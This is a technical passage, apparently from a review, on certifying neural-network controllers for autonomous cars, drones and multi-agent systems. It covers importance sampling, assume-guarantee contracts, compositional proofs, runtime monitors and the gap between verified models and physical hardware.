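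The component method also used more computation, because each component had its own 15 minutes. When the four components had to share 15 minutes, the deviations were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. With equal computation, then, the method has no clear advantage for a single road, but it becomes worthwhile when an analyst reuses the stored runs for many roads.

The gap was widest for the V-Shaped rule on the shuffled road, where whole-road simulation completed only 20 runs in 15 minutes and missed its reference value by 0.275. After an hour and 76 runs, its estimate was 0.513, which is 0.188 above the reference of 0.325. Chance is unlikely to explain this error, because if the true probability were 0.325, 76 runs would give an estimate this high less than once in a thousand times. Pomalapally and colleagues present the error as slow convergence, but the timed runs may have had a different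 mix of conditions from the reference runs.

### Why the result is an estimate and not a bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed margin for a simple count of successes, but that margin does not hold for reweighted runs. A run with weight 1.8 contributes up to 1.8 instead of 1, so the margin grows by the same factor. For 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, it rises from 0.043 to 0.077. If only 1% of the stored runs had entered the junction fast, each would have a weight of 90, and one crash among them would lower the estimate by 0.09. Hoeffding's margin would then be 3.9, which is useless because a probability lies between 0 and 1.

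Even these margins assume that the weights are exact, but in practice the weights are calculated from estimated densities. A kernel density estimate approaches the true density as the number of runs grows without limit, but this guarantee does not give a maximum error for 1,000 runs. The error tends to be larger when the state has many dimensions. In a sequence of several components, errors at one join also affect the densities at the next.

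The most serious problem arises when cars reach the junction in states missing from the stored runs. If the cars in all the stored runs entered slowly but 90% of cars arrive fast, the data contain no information about those 90%. They may all pass or all fail, so the true probability of passing could be anywhere from 0.099 (0.1 × 0.99) to 0.999 (0.099 + 0.9). Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that the correct weights do not exist in this case and that the data can only determine a range. More runs from the same starting states would not narrow that range.

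The software may not reveal the problem. The bell-shaped bumps never fall to exactly zero, so the software can always calculate a weight, even for a region with no runs. An analyst therefore has to compare the two sets of states before trusting the result.

A small overlap between the stored and actual distributions can be almost as bad as none. *Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of runs needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the stored and actual entry speeds follow bell curves of the same width with centres three standard deviations apart, reweighting needs on the order of 90 runs. If the centres are five standard deviations apart, it needs about 270,000.

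For these reasons, the method suits early development, when an engineer wants to compare many roads quickly. An engineer who needs a guarantee could instead use the worst case over all entry states, as in the bounds from confusion matrices. For the junction, this would give 0.80 minus a margin for sampling error, whatever the mix of slow and fast cars.

### Dividing the car instead of the road

Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, produces a lower bound with a stated confidence for a fixed mix of environments, described by one Scenic program. Each part of the machine has an *assume-guarantee contract*, which consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if G is true whenever A is true. For example, a radar's contract may guarantee a distance reading accurate to 0.1 metres, assuming the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide.

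An engineer can support a contract with different kinds of evidence:

- **Tests:** ScenicProver simulates the part in randomly drawn scenes and calculates a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability that it satisfies the contract. It sets the number of tests in advance or derives it from a time budget.
- **Proofs:** The engineer supplies a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proved contract has probability 1.
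- **Assumptions:** The engineer enters a probability and a confidence level, based for instance on a manufacturer's specification.

If perception satisfies its contract with probability at least p₁ and the brakes satisfy theirs with probability at least p₂, then both contracts hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This is because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, even if the failures tend to occur together. A further proof shows that the combined contracts imply the requirement for the whole car.

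ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Two results at 99.9% confidence each give a combined confidence of 99.8%. Without independence, the guaranteed confidence would still be 99.9% + 99.9% − 100% = 99.8%, so the assumption hardly matters with so few pieces.

ScenicProver can also combine tests and proofs for a single contract. If a proof covers some scenes, the tool counts them as successes without simulating them and uses the whole time budget on the others. This works only if the tool can determine from the initial scene, for example from the weather, whether the proof applies.

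### Emergency braking with three sensors

In the first case study, the car must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is accurate if the other vehicle is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no accuracy guarantee. When the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median, because at least two of the three readings lie in that range.

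Both conditions are met in 35% of the scenes. For these, Vin and colleagues proved that perception is accurate, assuming the sensor guarantees hold. They tested the other 65% in simulation. They also proved that the controller brakes whenever the measured distance is too small, and assumed that the brakes work as specified with 99% probability.

| Analysis after 8 hours | Perception | Brakes (assumed) | Whole car |
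|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in all scenes | 92.55% | 99% | 91.55% |
| Proof for 35% of scenes, tests for the rest | 95.59% | 99% | 94.59% |

Both results for the whole car have 99.8% confidence. With the proof, the analysis did better in 15 minutes than the tests alone did in eight hours.

The analysis in the first row already divides the car into parts, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a monolith. Their detailed results show that it proves the same property of the controller, makes the same assumption about the brakes, and tests only perception as a whole. The study therefore measures the benefit of the sensor guarantees, not the benefit of contracts over testing a complete car.

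The size of the improvement is also puzzling. Avoiding unnecessary tests should narrow the statistical margin without changing the measured success rate much. But the rate rose from 93.88% to 96.43%, which accounts for most of the improvement. Each analysis used several thousand scenes, so this difference is far too large to be chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated the guarantees that the proof relied on, or the two analyses tested different conditions. In the first case, the higher bound would not be valid for the simulated car.

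### A drone in the wind

The second case study provides a cleaner comparison because its baseline simulates the complete system. A drone flies along a wall and must stay more than a metre from both the wall and the ground, but approach either surface when too far from it. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assumed that each source is accurate under its rated conditions, and that the drone follows commands closely in moderate wind.

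These conditions cover 53% of the scenes, so the other 47% needed simulation. Neither analysis found a failure in eight hours. The baseline simulated 1,752 flights, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the success probability at 99.9% confidence. The analysis with contracts simulated 1,738 flights and could count another 1,980 scenes as successes, which raised the bound to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure probability therefore fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

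Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the proofs for the braking system by hand. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so using AI does not weaken the result.

Both bounds depend on the assumed sensor and actuator performance, which the tool does not check. Each bound also applies to only one distribution of scenes. If the drone had to fly along a different kind of wall, or if rain became more frequent on the car's roads, the proofs would remain valid as long as their assumptions still held. But the engineer would have to recalculate the share of scenes the proofs cover and repeat the tests for the rest.

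## What the method assumes where components meet

Importance sampling corrects for cars that enter a component in unusual states. But even a car that enters in a permitted state may drive through the component differently than it did in the isolated check. The result of that check applies to every environment containing the component only if the car's path depends only on the component and the entry state. On a complete track, the path might also depend on the next component, on information the controller stored earlier, or on other road users. In each of these cases, the car can crash even if every component check and join check succeeds.

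### Sensors that reach past the join

Suppose a car drives along the middle of a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A straight leads into a right turn whose inner corner lies 1 metre beyond the join. The controller drives straight ahead until the laser detects a corner at most 3 metres away, then steers right along a circle of radius 1.5 metres. We treat the car as a point.

Both isolated checks succeed. When the straight is checked, the corridor continues ahead and the car stays in the middle. When the turn is checked, the car starts 1 metre before the corner, steers right immediately, clears the corner by 25 centimetres and returns to the middle of the lane. But on the complete track, the laser detects the corner when the car is 2 metres before the join. The car starts turning there and hits the right-hand wall of the straight 1.3 metres later. The join check cannot catch this error because it starts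 from an exit region that the car never reaches.

The remedy is to check each component together with the components that may follow it. The number of checks then grows exponentially with the number of components within sensor range. For the racing car's five kinds of segment, the costs would be roughly as follows, if each check of a turn took as long as before:

| Further components in range | Component checks | Join checks | Hours for the turns | Days on 80 cores |
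|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 36,510 | 19 |
| 1 | 25 | 125 | 182,550 | 95 |
| 2 | 125 | 625 | 912,750 | 475 |

An option that takes less computation is to let every ray that crosses the join return any reading between the distance to the join and the sensor's maximum range. One check then covers all possible successors, but it may fail because of readings that no real track would produce. An engineer can also avoid the problem by starting every component with a plain stretch of corridor at least as long as the sensor's range.

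The racing car's 90-degree turns appear to have such a stretch. Ivanov and colleagues calculate each laser reading from the car's state relative to the current segment, so a check doesn't account for where the next segment bends. In the coordinates of the 90-degree right turn, the outgoing corridor lies between y = 5 and y = 6.5, so the inner corner is 5 metres past the start of the segment. The laser's range is also 5 metres, because Ivanov and colleagues found their scanner unreliable at greater distances in their earlier case study. A car that has not yet crossed the join is therefore too far from the corner for it to affect the readings. The rearmost rays cause no problem either, since they meet the side walls less than 40 centimetres behind the car.

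The 2021 paper does not state this requirement as an assumption of the proof. It also does not specify how far the corners of the 120-degree turns lie from the join, so readers cannot tell from its description whether those turns meet the requirement.

### Controllers that store information

The theorem behind the proof rule assumes that the controller's output depends only on the current observation. Filters, recurrent neural networks and mode predictors also use stored information, which the car carries from one component into the next.

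To see the danger, suppose that a controller stores a correction m, and that each component changes the car's offset e and the correction as follows:

- e → 0.5e + m
- m → m + 0.5e

In a check that always starts with m = 0, the offset halves on every component, so the entry region [−0.2, 0.2] seems safe. But if the car keeps m from one component to the next, an initial offset of 0.2 becomes 0.1, 0.15, 0.225, 0.338, 0.506 and 0.759. The walls are at ±0.6, so the car crashes in the sixth component. Training might not reveal the fault either if every run covers one component and starts with an empty memory.

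The entry region therefore has to include the stored information. With m included, the join check correctly fails. Checking one stored number this way is practical, but a recurrent network may store dozens. Even halving the range of each of 32 stored numbers would produce more than four billion boxes. A controller that uses only its last ten observations is easier to check, because after one second in a new component it has discarded everything from the previous one.

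The racing car's mode predictor stores a single guess out of five possible ones, but the published entry region specifies only position, heading and speed. The guess matters where track segments join because the end of a left turn and the start of a 90-degree right turn can produce identical laser readings, so the car may enter the right turn with "left turn" still stored. Ivanov and colleagues included the stored guess in the model they gave to Flow*, but they do not say which guesses the checks started from. Checking all five separately could take five times as much computation, unless an analyst proved that some never occur on entry.

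Statistical methods need the same assumption. Pomalapally and colleagues assume that the controller's action depends only on the current physical state. Their automaton tracks the specification but not the controller's memory.

### Quantities that run down

Some quantities in the entry region, such as battery charge, never return to their earlier values. If every component uses 10% of a full battery, a car that enters with the minimum permitted charge leaves with less than the minimum, so no entry region can work for tracks of unlimited length.

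Regions indexed by position solve the problem for shorter tracks. The car needs a full charge before the first component, at least 90% before the second, and so on down to 10% before the tenth. This certifies tracks of up to ten components. With five kinds of component and ten positions, certification could take 50 component checks. If the charge does not affect how the car drives, five are enough. Each check shows that a car entering with at least 10% charge completes the component and uses no more than 10%, so a car that starts fully charged has the required charge at every position.

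If the assembly rules require a charging station after at most nine components, the guarantee can again cover tracks of any length. The regions then depend on the number of components since the last charge, just as they depended on the number of consecutive lefts for the car with the bad left turn.

Errors in a robot's estimated position can accumulate in the same way. A robot that measures its position by counting wheel rotations might drift by 2 centimetres per component. If its controller tolerates an error of 10 centimetres, the certificate covers five components. The racing car avoids this because its laser measures the distance to the walls at every step.

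### Pedestrians, other cars and weather

The proof rule applies to components that follow one another. A pedestrian or a rain shower is instead present during a road segment, and checking each addition separately can miss a dangerous combination.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second detects pedestrians 15 metres ahead. On a dry road, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops within 10 metres. On a wet road, it brakes half as hard and needs 20 metres. The car passes a check with a pedestrian on a dry road and another on an empty wet road, but it hits a pedestrian when the road is wet.

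An analyst can check every combination when there are only a few additions. Six optional additions produce 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 320 component checks for five kinds of segment. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as more are added, particularly if the additions are other cars with their own controllers.

ScenicProver attaches assume-guarantee contracts to the parts of one machine, but these contracts can also divide a system among several agents. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the simplest rule. If one part of a system has property P whenever assumption A is true, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the whole system has P.

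*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this idea to a line of ten cars. The front car may accelerate or brake freely within fixed limits, and each of the others must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. Each follower has a *shield*, a filter that lets its learned controller choose only actions that keep the car safe. A shield for one follower needs only that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, whereas a shield for the whole line would have to take in ten speeds and nine distances.

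At first, only the last follower can have such a shield. A car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a collision it stops and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this, and the last car needs no assumption because nothing follows it. In their two case studies, dividing the problem this way reduced the time to compute the shields from hours to seconds. Since the followers all face the same problem, the argument should extend to lines of any length.

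### Circular assumptions

The line of cars has a natural order, in which each guarantee relies only on cars further back. At a junction, two cars may each have to rely on the other. Suppose they have these contracts:

- If car B never enters the junction, car A never enters.
- If car A never enters the junction, car B never enters.

The contracts allow both cars to enter at the same moment and collide, because both assumptions are then false and neither car has broken its contract.

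Păsăreanu and colleagues note that circular rules need an inductive argument to be sound. In this example, the contracts can refer to time. If B has not entered by step t, A does not enter at step t + 1, and vice versa. If both cars start outside the junction, neither can be the first to enter, so they never collide. The same argument does not prove progress, because if A waits until B has crossed and B waits until A has crossed, both cars satisfy their contracts and wait forever.

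*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows circular assumptions by certifying all the contracts together. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. This excludes the best outcome, in which the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If a contract requires the second agent always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

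For larger problems, the algorithm combines a model of the environment with an automaton for each agent's obligation. It looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of permitted actions satisfies all the obligations. The agents can then act without a central controller. During training, a learning algorithm searches the certified contracts for the one with the highest reward. However, certification needs a finite model of the whole system, including all the agents.

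Contracts can also combine agents working at the same time with tasks that follow one another. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) give each subtask a contract with a time limit and a required probability of success. An agent must be able to start its subtask from any state in which a preceding subtask may end, as with the racing car's entry regions. In one test, a chess king, knight and rook press plates on a grid to open gates until the king can reach a throne. In the final evaluation, teams succeeded in every run on all three benchmarks, though this is an observed success rate, not a proof.

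The method assumes that an agent with nothing to do does not interfere with the others. This is true on the grid because several agents can occupy the same square, but a robot parked in a narrow hallway would block it. Contracts are easier to apply to software that interacts only through defined messages. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, prove a separate invariant for each part of a database protocol, and the invariants together prove that the whole protocol is safe. Cars also interact through the space they occupy and the views they block, so their contracts have to describe these effects.

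### Components outside the certified set

The racing car's certificate covers turns of 90 and 120 degrees but not a turn of 100 degrees, even though that angle lies between them. At a 100-degree turn, the mode predictor might select the 90-degree network, and the car could leave the bend pointing 10 degrees towards the outer wall. If it then drove straight from the middle of the lane, it would hit the wall after 4.3 metres, or 1.8 seconds. The network would probably steer it back, since it responds to the laser readings, but no check has proved this. The certificate does not cover straights shorter than the certified minimum for the same reason.

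An analyst can extend the set by treating the angle φ as another state variable, which may start anywhere between 90 and 120 degrees and then stays constant (dφ/dt = 0). One component then represents infinitely many turns. The join checks can stay the same if the exit region describes the car's position and heading relative to the outgoing corridor.

The component check would take much more computing time. A change of 0.001 radians in the angle moves a wall 5 metres beyond the corner by 5 millimetres, which is the width of the boxes in the original check. Limiting the uncertainty to this amount would require dividing the range from 90 to 120 degrees into 524 slices. With 1,000 boxes per slice and about nine hours per box, the right turns alone would take 4.7 million hours, or nearly seven years on the 80-core machine. Wider slices might work, but they would increase the over-approximation.

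### Detecting an unfamiliar component

A *monitor* is a program that watches a running system and raises an alarm when the conditions of its certificate no longer hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) suggest using contracts for this purpose. One of their examples is a set of neural networks from a drone collision-avoidance system. For 177 regions of possible inputs, the researchers proved that the network gives no wrong advice, or at least avoids particular errors. In one region, the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the five scaled inputs differ from a reference point by at most 0.28 in total. A monitor can calculate how far each new input is from the regions' reference points and raise an alarm if the input lies outside all the certified regions.

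For the racing car, a monitor could compare the laser readings with those that the certified segments can produce. Suppose the car is 4.5 metres from the wall at the end of a corridor that bends right. The laser reading at 11.5 degrees to the right would be about 16 centimetres shorter in a 100-degree turn than in a 90-degree turn. An accurate scanner could detect this difference, provided the monitor also accounted for the car's heading.

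The alarm has to come early enough for the car to stop. If the throttle setting falls from 16 to 4, the speed equation becomes dv/dt = −1.633v, and the car rolls 2.4/1.633 = 1.47 metres. The car can also travel up to 24 centimetres between samples, so it needs about 1.7 metres in total. The laser detects the wall ahead at 5 metres, which leaves 3.3 metres, or 13 samples, to recognise the unfamiliar turn. But the existing certificate assumes a constant throttle and a speed of 2.4 metres per second, so the stopping manoeuvre would need its own check.

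A monitor that uses only laser readings cannot detect every unfamiliar component. A straight with a wet floor has the same walls as a dry one, so the difference appears only when the car moves differently than the model predicted.

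## From the verified model to the physical machine

A wet floor is only one way a real car can differ from its model. Every certificate described so far concerns a model, made up of equations for the machine's motion and rules for its sensor readings. The racing car's model assumes that the car always moves in the direction it points, that three measured constants describe its drive exactly, and that every laser ray returns the distance to the nearest wall. If one of these assumptions is false, the proof is still correct, but its conclusion may not apply to the real car.

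### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues measured this gap in their 2019 case study by running simulator-trained controllers on a physical F1/10 car. They had trained twelve networks to steer from 21 laser rays, six with DDPG and six with TD3, both reinforcement learning algorithms. They tried to verify each network for one 90-degree right turn and succeeded with seven.

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a ray bounces off such a surface, the scanner's reading looks like an open gap instead of a wall. Each controller drove ten runs of seven seconds with most of these surfaces covered and ten more with them uncovered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall.

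| Training algorithm | Controllers verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2 of 6 | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| TD3 | 5 of 6 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Both | 7 of 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

The cars were safe in 91% of the runs in the covered hallway but only 63% of the runs in the uncovered one. A few rays still failed in the covered hallway, and Ivanov and colleagues blame these failures for the remaining crashes.

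In the covered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). They conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when there are few reflections, but these nearly equal rates support a weaker claim. In the uncovered hallway, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight.

The effort needed to verify a controller was a better guide to its safety in the uncovered runs than the verdict was. Five controllers passed when the tool analysed the starting positions in slices of 0.5 centimetres, and these were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs. The two that needed slices of 0.2 centimetres were safe in 2 of 20. A network that reacts strongly to small changes in its input is harder to verify, and it probably reacts strongly to false readings too. But three controllers without a proof were still safe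 in eight or nine of their ten uncovered runs.

Simulation could reproduce the crashes. When Ivanov and colleagues made five random rays fail around the turn, four of the controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in zero, four, nine and nine of ten runs. But the team could not train a controller that coped with such faults.

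Ivanov and colleagues tested the 2021 compositional controller only in simulation. Its certificate assumes exact laser readings, so it does not cover errors caused by reflections.

### Adding the faults to the model

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of 115 real runs from the case study to build the faults into the model. It divides the sensor model into an ideal part, which calculates the correct readings, and a noise part, which alters them.

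The noise part depends on the kind of disturbance. Blur or a change of contrast alters a camera image gradually, so a neural network can learn to generate the altered image. A reflected ray jumps from the true distance to the maximum of 5 metres. A neural network is a continuous function, so if it generated the readings itself, it would also produce false values between the two. Waite and colleagues therefore train a classifier that only decides which rays fail:

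1. For each recorded scan, a statistical method called a particle filter estimates the car's position and heading.
2. The ideal model calculates the 21 distances that the scanner should have measured there.
3. A ray counts as faulty if its recorded distance differs from the ideal one by more than a threshold.
4. The classifier learns to predict the faulty rays from the position, the heading and the ideal distances. In the new model, every ray that it marks returns 5 metres.

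They also trained a *denoiser*, a network that tries to turn a faulty scan back into the ideal one, and placed it in front of one of the 2019 controllers. They then proved that the car completes the right turn within seven seconds without crashing, from any starting position in a 20-centimetre range.

The proof required 8,236 slices at about three hours each, or 24,600 hours of computation. In 2019, proving a similar property without faults for the same controller took 40 slices and about 90 hours.

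This result has no confidence level. The proof is certain for the faults that the classifier predicts, but there is no bound on how often the real faults differ. The classifier always predicts the same faults at a given position and heading, although a real ray may fail on one visit and not on the next. It was right about all 21 rays in only 87% of the scans it was trained on. Larger classifiers reached 98% and 100%, but Waite and colleagues had too few recordings to set any aside for testing, so these scores may partly reflect memorisation.

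Instead of a test, they simulated all twelve controllers with the predicted faults but without the denoiser, and compared the crash rates with those in the real hallway. They describe the match as very close for the four controllers they highlight, but ten of the twelve were safer in simulation than in reality. One controller was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only four of ten real ones, and another was safe in 29% of simulated runs but crashed in every real one. The simulated faults may therefore be milder than the real ones. Waite and colleagues leave testing the verified combination on a physical car to future work.

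### Measuring how close a run comes to failure

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does not show how much additional error a controller could tolerate. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, therefore give every simulated run a *robustness* value. For the racing car, this is the smallest distance by which the car stays within its safety limit during the run, and it is negative if the car crosses the limit. Reversing the sign gives a cost, which is higher for worse runs. Two measures summarise the costs of many runs:

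- The *value-at-risk* at the 90% level is the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. A value of −9 centimetres means that 90% of runs stay at least 9 centimetres within the limit.
- The *conditional value-at-risk* at this level is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

The method gives upper bounds on both measures with a chosen confidence. To bound the value-at-risk at level β from N independent runs, it takes a slightly higher percentile of the observed costs, namely

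β + √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ),

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, the bound for the 90% level is the 91.6th percentile.

Cleaveland and colleagues trained six new controllers for the right turn and simulated each one 50,000 times with each of three laser models. The first returns nearly exact distances. In the second, five randomly chosen rays fail for the whole run. The third is a generative network trained on real scans from the 2019 experiments. The table gives the value-at-risk in centimetres:

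| Controller | Nearly exact laser | Five failed rays | Learned laser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.07 | 11.13 | 12.22 |
| 2 | −5.89 | 8.40 | 8.53 |
| 3 | −3.66 | 16.49 | 11.88 |
| 4 | −9.05 | 2.63 | 10.60 |
| 5 | −6.68 | 4.13 | 8.01 |
| 6 | −4.98 | 3.00 | 5.45 |

All six controllers meet the 90% target with the nearly exact laser, but none does with the other two. Controller 6 rises from fifth place with the nearly exact laser to first with the learned one. Controller 1 falls from first to last, so an engineer who chose a controller from the ideal simulation would have picked the one that performs worst with the learned laser.

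The simulations with failed rays were a better guide, especially when the controllers were judged by their worst runs. Controller 4 had the lowest value-at-risk in these simulations, but controllers 5 and 6 had a lower conditional value-at-risk and also did best with the learned laser model.

The learned model only approximates reality, so Cleaveland and colleagues compared the steering commands it produced with those from real scans. For all six controllers, its commands were closer to the real ones than those from either of the other laser models, although they still differed noticeably for controller 5.

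They also prove how a difference between two systems affects the risk. If the two systems, run under the same random conditions, are never more than Δ apart, then

risk of the real system ≤ risk of the model + Δ.

To test this, they ran the laser model with failed rays and the learned one from the same starting states 5,000 times. The largest distance between paired cars was 2.6 to 2.9 metres, depending on the controller. For controller 6, the theorem therefore gives a bound of 0.03 + 2.81 = 2.84 metres on the value-at-risk, which is useless in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. The direct estimate of the value-at-risk was 5 centimetres. The bound is so loose because a small difference before the turn can decide whether a car completes it, and if only one of the pair does, the two may end up metres apart.

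### Statistical tests before deployment

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine training and statistical model checking. They begin with a small region of starting states from which a simplified linear model guarantees safety. Then they repeat a cycle:

1. Train a network on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
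2. Test it on new random scenarios. If it violates a safety limit or performs worse than promised, add the failed scenarios to the training set and return to step 1.
3. If it passes, enlarge the region along one axis and continue.

The final controller has a region where it fails in at most 1% of scenarios, with 99% confidence. In a single test, 459 successes in a row would show this, because a controller that fails 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing them all (0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099).

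However, the cycle can repeat the test many times, and Curcio and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. If the cycle tested 20 slightly different controllers that each fail just over 1% of the time, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 18%.

The two test systems were a quadrotor drone and a cart that balances a pole. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. If these factors refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, both correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, because the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve. Four conventional reinforcement learning methods failed the same test, violating the safety limits in about 2.5% to 54% of scenarios.

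Curcio and colleagues then ran their controllers on physical machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. Training with simulated sensor and motor noise helped. In one test without the fan, the cart started 28 centimetres from its target. The controller trained with noise settled after 1.7 seconds, while the controller trained without noise and a conventional linear controller each took about 19 seconds. On the drone, the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

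These experiments measured accuracy and speed, not how often the controllers fail, so they do not test the 1% figure. Confirming it on hardware would take hundreds of runs without a failure.

Controllers from the first round of the cycle had passed the same statistical test on their smaller regions, but they transferred less well. One of the two cart controllers failed to balance the pole, and both drone controllers failed in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. Another possible explanation is that the task took the machines outside the smaller regions that the certificates covered.

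The 1% figure assumes that starting states are spread evenly over the region, so chaining such certificates along a racetrack would also require correcting for the states in which cars arrive.

### How much model error a join can absorb

A worst-case proof can allow for model error explicitly. Suppose that, for every permitted entry state, the real car leaves a component within a distance d of where the modelled car leaves it. The proof still works if each exit region, enlarged by d in every direction, fits inside the next entry region. For lateral position, with both ranges centred on the same point, this means

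width of exit region + 2d ≤ width of entry region.

The modelled car must also keep an extra distance from the walls, equal to the largest deviation that can occur within the component. If both conditions hold, the induction over joins covers tracks of any length. The errors do not add up from one component to the next, because each component check covers every state in the entry region.

The regions that Ivanov and colleagues computed for the laser-guided car leave no margin. The exit and entry regions are both 8 centimetres wide, so 8 + 2d ≤ 8, and d must be zero.

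They slightly enlarged the regions before verification, but this helps little. The 20 boxes of 5 millimetres across the track imply an entry region about 10 centimetres wide. If the modelled car still left every segment within the original 8 centimetres, d could be 1 centimetre. However, they also enlarged the exit regions to absorb computation error, so the proven margin may be smaller.

The entry region permits only a speed of 2.4 metres per second, with no margin for error. If the motor constant c₂ were 1% higher than measured, the car would approach 2.424 metres per second and leave the certified region even if it drove perfectly straight.

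Whether a margin of 1 centimetre would be enough depends on how the closed loop treats small errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is wrong by 1 millimetre at every control step, and that each step multiplies the existing deviation by L. After n steps, the deviation can reach

1 mm × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1).

Over 70 steps, this comes to 59 centimetres for L = 1.05 and 1.9 centimetres for L = 0.95. A controller that steadily corrects deviations therefore limits how much they grow, but even 1.9 centimetres is too large for this car.

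A wider entry region can provide more margin for model error. The simplified car from the earlier sections halves its offset on every component and adds at most 0.1 metres. If model error adds up to d metres more, the region [−a, a] works when 0.5a + 0.1 + d ≤ a, so a must be at least 0.2 + 2d. Since the walls are at ±0.6, d could be almost 0.2 metres. A wider region might also work for the real car.

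This approach suits small errors, such as those from worn tyres or imprecise calibration, but not reflections. A reflection can make a ray that should measure 0.75 metres return 5 metres, and the resulting change in steering can send the car into a wall. An analyst has to include such faults in the sensor model, as Waite and colleagues did.

### Controllers too large to verify

The steering networks in these proofs are tiny. A network with 21 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output has 5,633 parameters. General-purpose robot models, which work from camera images and spoken or written instructions, commonly have billions, more than 170,000 times as many.

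The type of network matters as well as its size. Ivanov and colleagues avoided convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, because their tool would have had to expand each convolutional layer into a very large number of ordinary neurons.

Statistical methods do not have this limit, but Curcio and colleagues' method also retrains the network after every failed test, which took up to 31.5 hours on 1,000 processor cores for the drone. A robot that relies on cameras would also need a simulator with realistic images, including glare and reflections, which are harder to model than 21 laser distances.
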